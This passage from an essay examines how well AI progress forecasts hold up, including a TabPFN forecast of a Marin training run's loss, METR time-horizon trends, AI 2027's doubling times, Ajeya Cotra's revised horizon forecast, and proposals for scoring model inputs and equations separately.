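In 2026, the Marin project allowed a stricter test by publishing results while it trained a system with about 535 billion parameters. In *Meta Models*, Li and Liu (2026) froze a forecast of the system's loss on 25 August, about five hours before the next evaluation. They used TabPFN, a general-purpose program for predicting values in tables, and gave it the results of four smaller runs and the first 3.84% of the large one. They compared its forecast with that of Marin's official scaling law, which extrapolates from the four smaller runs.

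Over the next 14 evaluations, the average error was 0.0216 for TabPFN and 0.0576 for the official law. TabPFN did better because it was given the start of the large run. With only the smaller runs, its error was 0.0788, worse than the law's. Li and Liu ran a fairer comparison on seven completed runs from another Marin project, giving the same early results to TabPFN and XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method. After the first 20% of training, the average error was 0.0254 for TabPFN and 0.0237 for XGBoost.

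All 14 results fell inside TabPFN's 90% interval. If the results were independent, a correct 90% interval would contain all 14 only 23% of the time, so the interval may have been too wide. But the results came from a single run, in which a loss above the forecast at one evaluation will probably be above it at the next, so they provide much less evidence than 14 independent tests would. Li and Liu also settled the scoring rules after the first two results had arrived.

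Scoring ended at 14.61% of the planned training, and on 24 September the run appeared as crashed in the public log. The forecast for the finished system was a loss of 2.031, with an interval from 1.850 to 2.455. The loss had already reached 2.2525, so the run could have stopped improving and still ended inside the interval. The test supports short forecasts of a run in progress, but not yet the much longer forecast that a developer would want before paying for a run.

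Errors seem to grow the further a forecast extrapolates. In the seven completed runs, TabPFN's error for the final loss was about 0.005 at 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and 0.032 at 10<sup>23</sup>, which was 333 times the compute of the largest run it had learned from. This general-purpose predictor improved on a Chinchilla-type scaling law in these runs, but it needed the law as a starting point. Without one, its average error across the seven runs rose from 0.009 to 0.053.

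### Scoring forecasts of the time horizon

Forecasts of the time horizon can fail in three ways: in level, rate or target. On a logarithmic scale, the first two add up:

error after τ years = level error + τ × rate error

If the starting value is half the true one, the forecast is one doubling too low in every later year. Underestimating growth by one doubling a year puts the forecast five doublings too low after five years. In an error of target, the forecast matches the measurement, but the measurement isn't what the user cared about.

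METR's published trend underestimated how fast time horizons would grow. Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes in February 2025 and the doubling time at seven months. At that rate, the horizon would have reached 2.7 hours a year later, but METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Even the lower end of the confidence interval, about five hours, was nearly twice the trend's value. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but this explains only part of the gap. If Costa's comparison of the old and new task sets holds and the two agree at 50 minutes, 12 hours on the new set corresponds to nearly 8 hours on the old one. A forecaster who had used only data from 2024 onward would have done better, which is the reverse of what Farmer and Lafond found for older technologies.

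The AI 2027 timelines model erred in the opposite direction over its first months. The best systems had an 80% horizon of 10 to 15 minutes in early 2025, and the model's central doubling time of 4.5 months implied about 40 to 60 minutes by late November. METR measured 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. But the same system's 50% horizon was more than twice what METR's published trend predicted, so whether progress was faster or slower than expected depended on the success rate. One system is too little evidence to reject either forecast, but it shows why the forecast target has to include the success rate. Naam found that AI 2027 overestimated horizons more than 100-fold, but that finding compares the scenario with workplace records, so much of the error may come from a difference in targets.

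On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 by December. An estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came out within weeks. In March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) replaced the forecast with a guess of more than 100 hours.

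The January forecast of 24 hours technically hadn't failed yet, since the February figure was only 12 hours. But starting from 12 hours, even the old seven-month doubling time gives about 32 hours ten months later, and a four-month doubling time gives 68. Most of the error therefore came from the starting level. Her forecast started from five hours, and the next system more than doubled that in two and a half months. Her new guess also requires faster growth, since going from 12 to 100 hours in ten months means doubling every 3.3 months.

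The measurement may also be too poor to settle the question. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, contains almost everything Cotra had considered likely for December. That system solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time, and Cotra doubted that her colleagues at METR could build new tasks fast enough to measure horizons through the end of the year. She also questioned whether the unit still makes sense for projects of several weeks, which people can split into shorter tasks and divide among themselves. If agents could do the same, those that reliably finish 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any length. She thought this probably wouldn't work fully, because splitting up a six-month project well might itself take two months.

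### Panels of experts and proven forecasters

A panel reduces the influence of one person's judgement, but few long-range panel forecasts have been resolved. The *Hurdles* essay cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which the accuracy of expert predictions fell towards chance about five years ahead. It also cites a 2023 study of slow-moving political trends, in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead achieved a Brier score of 0.07. This is much better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, but if the events happened 8% of the time, always saying 8% would also have scored 0.07.

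Forecasters with good short-term records still disagree about AI. According to the *Hurdles* essay, Samotsvety's members expected more transformative change than the forecasters chosen for an existential risk study by the Forecasting Research Institute, a research group that runs forecasting tournaments. Expecting little change works well for questions about the next few months, so people can build a strong record that way and still be badly wrong about a technology that is changing quickly.

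Sarma and colleagues report that experts' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys conducted a year apart. The date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Neither forecast can be scored yet, because neither event has happened, but the changes show that one year's median is a poor guide to the next. Sarma and colleagues take some confidence from surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute all moving in the same direction. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since all three respond to the same new systems, and survey respondents and market traders can read the models' forecasts.

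### Why the AI record proves so little

Farmer and Lafond pooled 53 technologies, so an odd history in one had little effect on the result. AI forecasters have only one history, and dividing it into monthly results or separate benchmarks adds few independent data points, because a new method, such as training systems to reason step by step, raises most scores at once.

Another problem is that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, as Sarma and colleagues note, so nobody can properly score a five-year forecast on one of them. A replacement benchmark helps only if evaluators also run some of the old systems on it.

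Forecasters are right to improve their models as they learn, but doing so erases the record of their earlier forecasts. The acceleration at Anthropic doesn't count as a success for the AI Futures Project's November version, because the forecasters used METR's report of it to choose their simulation runs. The August version is the one to score, and even in its fastest forecast, so large an effect had less than a 4% chance. A calibrated forecaster should see about one such surprise in every 25 forecasts of this kind, so one doesn't prove that a model is bad, though several would. Readers can count these surprises only if forecasters keep their old versions, as Li and Liu did.

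Models of automated research are especially hard to backtest. In his METR note, Kwa doubted that a backtest on the years before 2026 was feasible, and his equations imply that it would reveal little. Suppose AI could do 37.5% of research tasks in January 2026, as in the earlier hand calculation, and effective compute had grown 13-fold a year until then. The automated share would have been about 4% in January 2023, making human labour 1.04 times as productive and, at Kwa's middle values, speeding up research by less than 1%. Even in January 2025, the speedup would have been only about 5%. Estimates of efficiency growth range from 2-fold to 6-fold a year, so no backtest on those years could distinguish his model from one in which AI never helps with research.

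### Tests that are possible now

The parts of such a model are easier to test than the whole. METR's note suggests estimating the automated share from records of people working with coding agents, with one judge assessing whether the agent succeeded and another how hard the task was. To learn how quickly automation spreads, researchers could give older systems the work that people now give to newer ones. Suppose a system from two years ago could do 20% of today's tasks and the current one can do 50%, while effective compute grew 169-fold between them. In Kwa's model, 1/v would then be ln 169 / (ln 1 − ln 0.25), or 3.7, near the slow end of his range of 1.5 to 4.2. Researchers could repeat the test with systems from other years. If the results didn't fit with roughly the same value, they would know before 2032 that the logistic formula was wrong.

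Short-term forecasts build up a record faster than long-term ones, but many are too easy to be informative, as Dafoe's criteria for near-term targets imply. The most useful are those on which rival models disagree by more than the measurement error. The constant and accelerating curves in the AI 2027 model, which both start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, show how long it can take for a disagreement that large to appear.

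| Months after the start | Accelerating curve divided by constant curve |
|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2 |
| 18 | 1.8 |
| 24 | 3.7 |

After a year, the curves differ by about 20%, while the top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 times the bottom. A correct forecast after one year would therefore give almost no evidence for one curve over the other. Two years might be enough to tell the curves apart, but only with a test that can still measure the best systems.

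Modelers can learn more from each result by scoring inputs and equations separately. They would freeze the model and its projections for compute, staff and spending, then later rerun the same equations with the inputs that developers actually used. If the second run matches the outcome and the original forecast doesn't, the projections were wrong and the equations may still be sound. Updated inputs moved the median of Davidson's 2023 model about a decade earlier, so a score based on its original date alone would not have separated errors in the inputs from errors in the equations. The same procedure would work if governments slowed AI development, because the frozen model should predict the slower progress when given the lower compute figures.
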